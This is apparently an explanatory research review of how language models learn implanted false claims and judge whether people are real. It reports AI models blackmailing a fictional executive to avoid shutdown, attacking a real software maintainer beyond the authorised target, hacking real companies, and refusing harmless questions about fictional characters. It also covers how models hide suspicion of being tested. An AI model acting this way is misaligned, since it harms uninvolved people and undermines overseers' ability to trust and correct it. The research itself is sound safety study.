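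They conclude that models are biased towards learning a claim as true, but they do not know where the bias comes from. Penman suggests that the warnings may contain too few words compared with the rest of the document. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the models' belief in the claim stayed high even when warnings surrounded every mention of it. Models may also have seen too few documents of this kind to learn how to treat them. A small attempt to teach models this had mixed or negative results.

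### The case of Harry Potter

It is puzzling that models treat Harry Potter as fictional if labelling text as fiction has so little effect. As described earlier, Qwen3-14B gave him a 1% chance of being real before it was finetuned on other material.

In reply to this objection, a *Negation Neglect* co-author said that many documents plainly describe Harry Potter as the subject of books and films. A sentence such as "Harry Potter is a fictional wizard" contains the information within the sentence itself, as did the denials that models learned. The co-author also described an unpublished experiment in which half of the documents supported a claim and half contained denials of this form. Models' belief in the more implausible claims ended up near zero. A moderate amount of direct commentary can therefore outweigh many pages that treat the story as true. The co-author also suspected that assistant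 training plays a part, which would fit the drift experiments by Nutter and colleagues.

If this explanation is right, a stored reality mark depends on how much people have written about a character from outside the story. Thousands of pages discuss Harry Potter this way, but probably very few discuss Mia Troy, a Hollywood actor in one of the romance novels that Roland and So collected. A model's training text may describe her only as a woman who makes films and recovers from a car accident, without ever saying that she is invented. The model could still recognise the passage as fiction from its style. The labelled documents don't rule this out, because they imitate factual writing and online discussion, so their style contradicts the label.

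Some evidence suggests that an existing story can give a model a fictional setting for a false claim. The researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on documents that described a magnitude 9 earthquake destroying San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often recalled the earthquake in its written reasoning and then dismissed it as fictional, for instance as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. The documents did not appear to mention fiction, and adding warnings did not noticeably make such dismissals more common. One of the researchers suggested, with little confidence, that a model needs a fictional setting to fit a claim into, and that a bare denial does not provide one. The same researcher also thought that the training had probably been too weak.

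An independent experimenter tried to supply such a setting by attributing documents to a known fiction author. This reduced belief much more than stating that the documents were false. But the test used only one claim, and when challenged, the experimenter said the result was largely due to differences in wording, since any mention of athletics or medals in the label seemed to matter. The test is therefore weak evidence that models learn better from a familiar kind of fictional label.

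*Negation Neglect* describes rough early trials in which models sometimes repeated a retracted scientific paper's findings when asked about its topic, although they identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. The trials are hard to interpret because training data may also include copies of the paper from before its retraction. Still, they illustrate how a model could store "Emma Bovary ran up debts" and "Emma Bovary is a character" as separate facts and recall the first without the second.

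Chatbots in public use have made a similar mistake, describing a made-up disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team published two blog posts and two papers about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented. In the papers, the team thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and, in at least one, stated outright that the paper was made up. By April 2024, months later, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real. Some of these answers may have come from live web searches rather than training. In that case, the chatbots either overlooked a disclaimer in the text they retrieved or never retrieved the part that contained it.

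### How a model represents an implanted claim

A model could answer as if Sheeran had won while still representing the story internally as false or made up. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) looked for this mismatch. The researchers used synthetic document finetuning to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to absurdities, such as a different law of gravity.

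In the first test, a truth probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most absurd claims. The probe gave similar results when a claim appeared only in the prompt, even though models often abandoned prompted claims when challenged. The probe's classification alone therefore doesn't show that a model has accepted a claim.

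In a second, stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. Since the training included implanted truths, the probe could not succeed just by recognising recently learned material. It still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it failed on every claim about events after the model's training data ended and on three of the five about slightly earlier events. The method found no single direction that separated these plausible inventions from real knowledge, and a claim that a private person broke a wrist would be at least as plausible.

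Slocum and colleagues broke the direction of a similar probe down into dictionary features. One of the features associated with implanted falsehoods responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon or an elephant lifted by a helium balloon. This feature seems closer to a distinction between possible and impossible events than to a marker for invented people. Other features responded to how normal or surprising something was, and the researchers think the probe partly relied on how often the generated documents used words about surprise.

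Sutradhar and Roger translated activations into words with the model's output matrix *Wᵤ*, as Tuomi did. To read an intermediate layer *l*, they first used a fitted matrix *Jₗ* to convert its activations *hₗ* into the form that the model uses at its last layer:

*word scores = Wᵤ · norm(Jₗhₗ)*

In the original Qwen3-8B, words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" were prominent while the model processed an answer that asserted a false claim. After synthetic document finetuning, these words faded for the claim the model had learned but not for other false claims, so the model had not lost its general ability to reject falsehoods. Measuring these words could still miss a model that registered the claim as a story, because the words are about error rather than fiction.

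Implanting these claims can still cause the reality drift described earlier. When Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on five of the *Negation Neglect* claims, the model's cloze gap shrank from 87 to 67 points.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the people and institutions in their documents, including the experts cited as sources. One version used well-known real ones, another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed them. The model learned the false claims equally well from all three.

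The model can learn about the invented experts along with the claim. One set of documents credited a Dr. Elena Marconi with discovering that traders unconsciously follow the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers later asked the trained model to repair a trading program, it cited Marconi's 2018 research as a basis for the work. They had not asked about her, and the model treated her as an ordinary scientist.

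### Training a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues had already found that simple disclaimers weakened belief only in the most absurd claims. Even attributing a document to "Makebelievistan" did not weaken belief in the others. They did prevent belief by training the model on conversations in which the system prompt set out the false account and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt, the model did not believe the claims.

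Their explanation is that the training changed how the model handles role-play and left its ordinary knowledge alone. That would fit the Darwin experiments, in which playing a character hardly changed what the model represented as true. But the system prompt also contained the whole false account, so the model could copy the claims from there, and training put less pressure on it to store them. *Negation Neglect* found the same effect without any instruction to pretend. In its experiment, the user's message contained a paragraph describing the claim, which the model was not trained to predict, and the model absorbed no belief from the document that followed. The instruction to pretend may therefore have been unnecessary.

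When a model learns to predict the later chapters of a novel, the earlier chapters could protect it in a similar way, because they already contain most of the information it needs about the characters. Nobody has tested this, and it would not explain what happens to the facts in the opening chapter.

### Changing what the training teaches

Penman's remedy changes the training and leaves the documents unlabelled. During finetuning, each document produces a gradient *g*, which determines how the weights should change to make its words easier to predict. Goggles, a set of small networks, computes a correction *r* from the model's activations and gradients, and the training uses *g + r* instead of *g*. The corrections apply only to a small set of added weights, and the model runs without Goggles after training.

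To train Goggles, Penman generated about 40,000 documents on some 4,000 subjects and added four of the six *Negation Neglect* claims. Penman told one copy of Qwen3-8B, called the teacher, that the content was fictional and had it answer questions about each subject. One of its answers describes a wonder material and adds that the material, the researcher behind it and the institute are all fictional. A second copy, which was not given that instruction, then learned from the documents through Goggles. Penman adjusted Goggles until the second copy's answers resembled the teacher's, while its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

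The tests used subjects that were new to Goggles, including Holloway and 24 invented novelists. An answer counted as resisting if it was coherent and treated the content as false. An answer that made up opening hours for Holloway's practice treated him as real, even if it never called him a dentist. A second version of Goggles attributes the documents to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead of calling them fictional.

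| Subject | Unlabelled documents | Documents with warnings | Goggles, "fictional" | Goggles, "safety test" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% | 94% | 99% |
| Brennan Holloway, dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% | 90% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% | 93% |
| 50 other inventions | 7% | 12% | 94% | 98% |

The invented novelists are the best evidence here of how the model treats fictional people. Warnings had no measurable effect on whether it treated them as real, while Goggles made it treat them as fictional in about nine out of ten answers. Penman's summary figure of roughly 91% appears to combine both versions of Goggles, and the version that labels content as fictional averages 88% over the four rows.

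In-context distillation, a simpler method, worked about as well where Penman tried it. It trains the model on the documents and on a teacher model's correctly framed answers at the same time. It reached 95% for Sheeran and 100% for Holloway, but it needs new questions and answers for every subject. Goggles needs them only once, and training it takes about 12 hours on 16 high-end Nvidia chips. Penman has tested Goggles on just one model, and it stops working if later finetuning uses a lower learning rate (smaller steps) than Goggles was trained with.

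These results show that a model's weights can hold the information that a person is invented, even when the documents present that person as real. They do not show that a model would work this out from the documents, because the researcher chooses which ones go through Goggles. It is also unclear how specific the learned information is. About 99% of the strength of the added weight changes lay along a single direction, which could reflect a general habit of calling unfamiliar things fictional. Penman checked for damage to the model's general knowledge and to its knowledge of true facts related to the invented subjects, and found little. A more demanding test would be to train the model on obscure real novelists without Goggles and on invented ones with it, in the same run, and then ask it which ones were real.

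## Staged scenarios: treatment of people the model takes to be unreal

In some safety tests of language models, researchers invent a company, its staff and their emails, give the model a job there, and record what it does when it has an opportunity to harm someone. If a model treats people well because it classes them as real, it should treat these people worse when it classes them as invented. These staged scenarios therefore come closer than probes or quizzes to testing whether a reality mark causes a model to treat people differently.

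The best-known example is the blackmail scenario from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. An executive called Kyle is about to shut the model down, and the model can accept this, argue against it, or threaten to expose his affair. Anthropic also used this scenario in its work on emotion vectors.

The researchers closed off the milder options. Lynch told Transformer, in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, that if a model tried to email the chief executive, the team added to the prompt that the chief executive was on a plane. The blackmail rate therefore indicates what a model will do under pressure, not how often it would threaten anyone in ordinary use.

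### When the model says that Kyle is real

In one version, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was in a test. This is the opposite of what we would expect if doubting Kyle's existence made the model careless about him.

However, the model determined which runs went into which group, so the comparison shows only a correlation. For example, the model might read the emails carefully in 100 runs and hastily in another 100. Careful reading would make it more likely to notice both that the scenario is contrived and that blackmail is wrong. What the model says about the scenario would then correlate with whether it blackmails, even if saying it had no effect on what the model does.

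| | Says "test" | Says "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Careful runs (5% blackmail) | 4 of 80 | 1 of 20 |
| Hasty runs (60% blackmail) | 6 of 10 | 54 of 90 |
| All runs | 10 of 90 (11%) | 55 of 110 (50%) |

The bottom row looks much like the actual result, even though the model's judgment about the scenario has no effect in this example. The influence could also run the other way, with a model choosing an action first and then describing the situation to fit it.

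### Suppressing the idea of a fictional scenario

To find out whether a model's suspicion changes its behaviour, researchers have to change the suspicion themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an attempt to do this by steering. The main test used 100 written scenarios in which the model could act unethically in its own interest, for example by deleting evidence of its misconduct. Without steering, over 80% of the model's responses stated that it seemed to be in a test, and none included harmful behaviour.

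The researchers then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time, that they suspected of supporting this awareness. One came from subtracting the activations for two sentences:

*v = h("The following is a fictional scenario.") − h("The following is a real scenario.")*

Three others came from similar contrasts, such as testing versus ordinary conversation. The remaining ten were dictionary features with labels such as "Fictional content and entities" and "Living in a simulation or dream".

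| Condition | Said that it was in a test | Acted harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Over 80% | 0% |
| One of the 14 directions suppressed | Significantly less often, for every direction | 0% to about 9%, mostly 5% or less |
| One of ten random features steered | Less often, but by a smaller amount | 0% |

The random features are an important control. If disturbing the model were enough to make it misbehave, some of them should have produced harmful actions too. But the control works better for the dictionary features than for the fictional-against-real direction. Anthropic gave the random features the same length as the dictionary features but scaled the contrast directions separately, so the contrast directions may have disturbed the model more or less than the random features did. The highest rate also comes from only one of 14 attempts, and the researchers had tuned the steering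 strength to produce visible effects without garbling the text.

In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always said it was in a test, and suppressing the directions raised harmful actions from none to at most a few. In scenarios about financial crime, it mentioned a test only 10% of the time, and suppressing the directions never produced harmful actions. Without any steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 acted harmfully in about 11% of the main scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also improved in other ways. When the company later suppressed Claude Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested, harmful behaviour hardly changed.

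Sonnet 4.5 was also tested in 50 longer audits, in which another model improvised the scenario. At least two directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour when suppressed: the fictional-against-real direction and a feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content". With the latter suppressed, the model trained a system on real users' data marked "Do Not Use", after writing that doing so would violate the policy. In general, the steered model went along with harmful instructions but did not pursue harmful aims of its own.

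Steering Sonnet 4.5 away from "fictional" made it, if anything, less careful. It should have become more careful if it behaves worse when it thinks nobody real can be hurt. However, the two sentences used to derive the direction describe a scenario and mention no person, so the direction may represent only the scenario's framing, not whether anyone in it exists. Many of the harms were also to records, rules or companies. Anthropic adds that the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning, or that a direction may mix awareness of tests with a tendency to behave ethically, though it considers the second explanation less likely.

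### Suspicion that the model does not mention

A model can recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). When AISI asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so counting only spontaneous remarks would have suggested that awareness had fallen.

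Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6. Their method trains two copies of the model together. One turns an activation *h* into a short description in ordinary English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error

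*‖h − ĥ‖²*

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation. A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so the first copy learns to describe what the activation contains.

In one run of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Such descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, so the researchers checked in three ways whether they track awareness of tests.

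First, they compared tests with ordinary use. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. This happened in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and both of those sessions were about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, none of the model's responses mentioned suspecting a test. Second, steering the model towards or away from awareness of tests raised or lowered the measure as expected. Third, rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

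The measure is useful for comparisons but does not give the probability that a model suspects a test. In the blackmail scenario, it detected awareness less often than awareness appeared in the model's written reasoning, probably because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response of thousands. A "constructed scenario" also implies that Kyle is made up, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured awareness of tests, not whether the model thought he was real.

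Other methods have done less well. Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They then checked whether probes, a readout of activations as words, or models trained to answer questions about activations could predict which responses contained the symbol. None did so reliably. Donnelly and colleagues did not check natural language autoencoders.

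Their experiment provides little evidence about staged people, though. The symbol appeared in over 90% of answers to a standard multiple-choice exam but in almost none of the blackmail-type scenarios, even when the model was told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. The trained model had learned to react to exam questions, which Kyle's inbox doesn't resemble.

Newer models mention far more often that they might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. At that rate, only about four in 100 runs would be free of this suspicion, leaving few for a comparison like the one by Lynch and colleagues.

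### Telling the model that the deployment is real

A simpler way to change what a model believes about a scenario is to tell it. Sutradhar and Roger trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to treat text in a marked part of the prompt as fact. They then gave it the blackmail scenario with an added statement that the mailbox was a live corporate account and that an ordinary mail scheduler had produced the time notices.

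| Where the statement appeared | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13 of 120 |
| In the part marked as fact | 8 of 120 |
| Elsewhere in the system prompt | 13 of 120 |
| In the user's message | 20 of 120 |

None of the three placements differs clearly from the runs without the statement. With groups of this size, the experiment could reliably detect only a rise from 11% to about 25% or more, so it rules out a large effect but not a moderate one.

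The model also showed little suspicion for the statement to reduce. It called the scenario a test in only 5 of 120 runs without the statement, and in 3 of 120 when the statement was in the part marked as fact. The model's earlier training affected the blackmail rate more than any statement about the deployment did. The original model blackmailed Kyle in 121 of 240 runs, and the trained model did so in 33 of 240. A live account suggests that its users are real, but nothing in the statement identifies Kyle as a real person.

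### Two beliefs with opposite effects

"This is a test" usually implies both that someone is checking the model's behaviour and that the people in the scenario do not exist. Believing the first gives the model a reason to behave well, but believing the second gives it a reason to be less careful, at least if it cares only about real people. Nearly all the experiments above change both beliefs together.

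A simple model shows how much this can hide. Let *W* be 1 if the model believes that someone is checking and 0 if not, and let *U* be 1 if it believes that Kyle is unreal and 0 if not. Then

*blackmail rate = b + wW + uU*

Suppose the base rate *b* is 20%, being checked lowers it by 15 points (*w* = −15), and Kyle being unreal raises it by 10 points (*u* = +10).

| | Kyle is real | Kyle is unreal |
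|---|---|---|
| Nobody is checking | Ordinary private use: 20% | Private role-play: 30% |
| Someone is checking | Monitored trial at a real company: 5% | Safety test: 15% |

One of the model's beliefs about the situation changes the rate by 15 points, and the other changes it by 10 points in the opposite direction. A researcher who compares a safety test with ordinary use sees only the net difference of 5 points and might conclude that these beliefs hardly matter. If the two effects were equal in size, the researcher would see no difference, even though the model's treatment of Kyle depended heavily on whether it thought he existed.

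The same example shows why the results for Sonnet 4.5 don't rule out that the model gives less weight to people it takes to be unreal. If suppressing "fictional scenario" removed both beliefs, harmful behaviour would rise from 15% to 20%, because losing the belief that someone was checking would increase it more than believing Kyle was real would reduce it.

In the blackmail scenario, if Kyle is unreal, so is the shutdown, and threatening him achieves nothing. A model might therefore leave an unreal Kyle alone because it has no motive to threaten him, not because it cares about him or fears getting caught. This could partly explain the low rate of blackmail when Claude Opus 4 said it was in a test.

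Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, draw a closely related distinction between simulation awareness (the model thinks its surroundings are simulated) and evaluation awareness (the model thinks someone is testing its alignment). They warn that simulation awareness could make a test overstate how badly a model would behave in real use, and that evaluation awareness could make a test understate it.

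Their results from 100 simulated hacking exercises fit this pattern. In each exercise, the model had an authorised target but could also attack outsiders, such as the volunteers who maintain public software. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32%. Claude Opus 5.5 often suspected an alignment test and never tried to deliver malicious code. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs and tried to deliver malicious code in 60%. But the three models differ in many other ways, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether the newer Claude models are better aligned or only better at recognising such tests.

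### Real people whom a model called simulated

The victims in all these scenarios are invented, so a model that says so is right. AISI built the exercises after an incident in July 2026 in which the victims were real. AISI had been testing Mythos 5's hacking skills on a simulated company network from which the model could reach the internet. When its approved attempts failed, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person with no connection to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

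According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model reasoned that the public site hosting the project was "genuinely real" but still concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. It correctly recognised that its instructions were part of a test, but this did not help it recognise that the developers it was targeting were real people outside the test.

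Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation, where the model could not affect anyone. In long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary that indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

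After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original transcript. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

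This is the clearest case so far in which a model can correctly judge whether a person is real, but that judgement doesn't protect the person. Six of the seven models in AISI's replays often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. It was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

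During the task, the model may also never have considered whether the maintainer exists. A direct question prompts it to work this out, just as the cloze test does with Sherlock Holmes. In the runs where models attacked, their reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems between 11% and 57% of the time, depending on the model.

When Mythos 5 did call the maintainer simulated, its reasons were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave, all in favor of the maintainer being simulated. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which a model's aim of finishing the task influences its conclusions.

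If they are right, "this person isn't real" was partly a result of the decision to attack. This backwards influence could distort the comparison by Lynch and colleagues, and it would make a model's statements about who exists poor evidence of why it treated someone as it did. But the replays cover only hacking tasks, and they took place in a simulation that some models may have noticed. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra for that reason.

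### How to separate the two beliefs

An experiment could separate the two beliefs by using AISI's method of editing the summary to cover all four combinations in the table above. One edit would change whether a person exists, the other would change whether anyone will check the model's work, and neither would mention a test.

The harm should make sense whether or not the person exists. For example, a model drawing up a staff rota could finish sooner by sending everyone a colleague's private medical details. In one version, the summary states that the colleague has worked at the company for nine years. In the other, it states that the company is trying out its rota software with made-up staff. In each case, the summary also states either that a manager reads every message the assistant sends or that nobody does. The rota is equally hard in all four combinations, so the model always has the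 same motive to take the shortcut.

In separate copies of each run, the researchers would ask whether the colleague exists and whether anyone will check the messages. The answers would show whether each edit had changed only the belief it was meant to change. Researchers would then calculate the effect of existence as

*½ [(unreal, checked − real, checked) + (unreal, unchecked − real, unchecked)]*

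where each term is the share of runs in which the model reveals the details. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% reliably takes about 200 runs with a real colleague and 200 with an unreal one, or 100 for each of the four versions. Finding out whether existence matters more when nobody is checking would take several times as many.

If the model revealed a colleague's details more often when the colleague was unreal, whether or not anyone was checking, its treatment of people would depend on whether it took them to be real. If only checking changed how often it revealed details, the reality mark would be irrelevant to this kind of harm. The model might also answer correctly that the colleague was real and still reveal the details just as often, as in AISI's replays.

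Steering would provide a second test. The direction for existence should come from prompts that differ only in whether Kyle is real, for instance by subtracting the activations for "You are being tested, and Kyle is a real employee" from those for "You are being tested, and Kyle is an invented employee". A second pair of prompts that don't mention a test would show whether the direction is the same outside tests. The direction for testing would come from prompts that describe Kyle the same way and differ only in whether the model is being tested. Random directions of equal length would serve as controls, which were missing for the fictional-against-real direction in Sonnet 4.5.

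The written version works only if the model believes the summary. A model that suspects a test in 96% of cases may treat both the nine-year employee and the unread messages as invented. Researchers could avoid this by using models that suspect tests less often, or by making the notes true. To make them true, they could recruit volunteers who agree to have a harmless secret in a real mailbox, and set up matching mailboxes that belong to nobody.

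## Mistakes in use: characters treated as people and people treated as characters

In ordinary use, a chatbot can give a fictional character the protection due to a real person, or it can make the opposite mistake and treat a real person as part of a story. How many chances it has to make either mistake depends partly on how often users ask for fiction.

### How much chatbot use is fiction

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) counted requests for fiction in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with two free chatbots that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. Of the 573,453 in English, 35% had the word "story", "dialogue", "script" or "scene" in a user's prompt. But this keyword search also matched programmers' questions about scripts, and it could miss a prompt such as "What if Arya was a Lady?", which is about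 a character in *Game of Thrones*.

The researchers therefore gave another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, the first three exchanges of each conversation and asked whether the user was requesting fiction. They defined fiction broadly, as anything imaginative, speculative or not grounded in real-world facts. They also labelled 300 random conversations by hand. In this sample, the researchers had labelled as fiction 97% of the conversations that o4-mini classified as fiction, and o4-mini identified 94% of those they had labelled as fiction. Across the whole collection, it classified 195,271 conversations, or 34%, as fiction.

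Two percent of the people who asked for fiction account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and counting only one conversation per user lowers fiction's share from 34% to 7.1%. The chatbots required no account, which may have attracted unusual users.

Most requests for fiction are easy to recognise because the user asks for a story. Stories that read like reports are harder to recognise. A classifier that looks for requests would miss a novelist who wrote only "my neighbour Anna broke her wrist", so its count does not measure how common such messages are.

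### One reply, three explanations

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the scene in which Emma Bovary takes her own life, and it replies with a crisis line number. The model may have failed to recognise that Emma is a character. It may have recognised this but followed a rule, from its training or its system prompt, to give the number whenever suicide is mentioned. Or it may have been cautious because it could not know whether the user was in danger. In that last case the model made no mistake about Emma, because the number was meant for the user.

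A simple calculation shows why the reply doesn't reveal which explanation is right. Let *p* be the probability, in the model's estimate, that a real person is at risk. Let *L* be the harm of withholding the number from someone who needs it, and *c* the cost of giving it to someone who doesn't. Withholding it has an expected cost of *pL*, and giving it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, so giving it is better whenever

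*p > c / (c + L)*

If failing a person in danger is 99 times as bad as annoying a novelist, a model should treat the danger as real whenever it estimates the probability that it is real at above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The model should then give the same reply at 2% as at 98%, so even one that distinguishes characters from people very well would look as if it could not.

The case for caution is strong here, because a story may be about its writer. Someone who cannot bear to write "I" may write "she" or use Emma's name. But the same calculation gives less support for refusing to write the scene at all. If a refusal is 25 times as bad for the novelist as an unwanted phone number and protects a user at risk equally well, the threshold rises to 25/(25 + 99), or about 20%.

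Comparing replies under different conditions is more informative than examining a single reply. If the crisis number disappears when the developer removes a safety instruction, that instruction was probably responsible. If it disappears when the user mentions Flaubert, the mention may have helped the model identify Emma as his character, or it may have lowered the model's estimate of the risk to the user.

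### Keeping James Bond's secrets

Refusals to reveal a character's private details are a simpler case, since a made-up password cannot expose anyone. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Twenty-five ask for private information about fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Replies that rejected a question as senseless, for instance because Bond isn't real, counted as acceptable. The models tested date from 2023, so the rates below don't show how current chatbots behave.

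| Model | Refused fully | Refused partly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 4% |
| Llama 2, with its original system prompt | 44% | 36% |
| Llama 2, without a system prompt | 16% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B, with a safety prompt | 8% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B, without a system prompt | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the 250 questions, and 13 of those 16 were about fictional characters. It probably did not mistake Bond for a real person, since it replied to a question about Garfield's immigration status that a cartoon cat doesn't have one. But nearly all its full refusals were the same short apology with no reason given, so their wording doesn't show why it refused any particular question.

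The two Mistral rows are better evidence. Both come from the same weights, so the model had the same information about James Bond in each. Adding a safety prompt still raised full or partial refusals from none to 12 out of 25. A rule overriding the distinction explains this better than ignorance does. Llama 2's refusal to explain how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty* even mentioned the fictional setting. The reply was that it could not advise on harming anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life".

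Röttger and colleagues suspect that the models were responding to particular words, such as "kill", rather than to the meaning of the question. If so, the models may have refused without using any information about the character. They would then refuse such questions about Bond and about a real person alike, and a reality mark would play no part in the refusal.

The researchers also give a reason for tolerating some of these refusals. If a model relaxes its rules whenever a request is set in a novel or a game, people can obtain harmful instructions by adding "in a novel". A developer might therefore deliberately choose a blunt rule because it cannot check what users intend. The model would then be applying the developer's cautious rule, but from the outside its refusals would look the same as those of a model that overreacts to words.

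### A two-dollar fee and the FBI

Models working as agents sometimes appeal to real authorities from inside a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending machine business to run, with $500 and a daily fee of $2. The agent could search the web and email suppliers. The suppliers were based on real wholesalers, but GPT-4o wrote their replies.

In the shortest of its five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed an order had arrived before it had. It could not stock the machine, concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the $2 fee continued, it wrote an email to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reporting an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When told to carry on, it replied that the matter was now solely for law enforcement.

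Failure to recognise the simulation explains only part of what happened. A fee that continues after a business closes would not normally be a matter for the FBI in the real world either, so the model had also misunderstood its situation. Deliberate caution is a poor explanation, because a false report to the police would do harm if the world were real. The model's later messages, which announced that the business was "metaphysically impossible" and that its quantum state had collapsed, read more like a farce than a complaint. The model may have begun by misreading a delivery date and ended by continuing a comic story it had started.

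In two other transcripts, the model's style was a poor guide to what it represented. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote that it would "advance the simulation to the next day", and kept trying to run the business. Gemini 2.0 Flash began narrating its own actions as a story about an agent "listlessly staring into the digital void". It still kept track of the facts of its situation while narrating. It noticed the date on an email, worked out that its products had arrived and went back to selling them.

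A model that mistakes a character for a person will not necessarily treat it kindly. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly believed that a supplier called Adrian Everett had charged it without delivering. It sent him daily threats, one of which gave him one second to pay $30,926.50. If Haiku thought Everett was real, that did not stop it from threatening him.

### Real companies in an invented exercise

The opposite mistake occurred in a hacking test in May 2026. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies, which it mistook for authorised targets. The testing firm, Irregular, had designed its exercises around a fictional company whose name overlapped with a real internet domain, and had accidentally left some of the test environments connected to the internet. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up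 hacking three real companies?* reports similar incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Google says that Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real. If that is accurate, a failure to tell real companies from fictional ones is a good explanation for its earlier behaviour, because the behaviour changed when its judgement did. In the replays of the Mythos 5 incident, by contrast, the model kept attacking even with notes stating that its target was a real person.

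### Users drawn into a story

Mistaking a person for a character is more serious when that person is the user. In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google over the suicide of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. According to *'Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real'* (Chow, 2026), published in TIME, the father alleges that Gemini acted as Jonathan's lover, sent him on missions against imagined enemies and encouraged him to end his life. Google told TIME that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play, and that Gemini had made clear that it was an AI and had referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times.

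According to the complaint, Gavalas asked Gemini in August 2025 whether they were role-playing. The Miami Herald quotes the alleged answer: "Is this a 'role playing experience'? No." If Gemini was playing a part, it could have given that answer in character, since a character in a spy story would deny being in one. Asking a model directly is a reasonable way to find out whether it knows that Sherlock Holmes is fictional, but the answer is much less informative during a role-play, where truth probes can also become unreliable.

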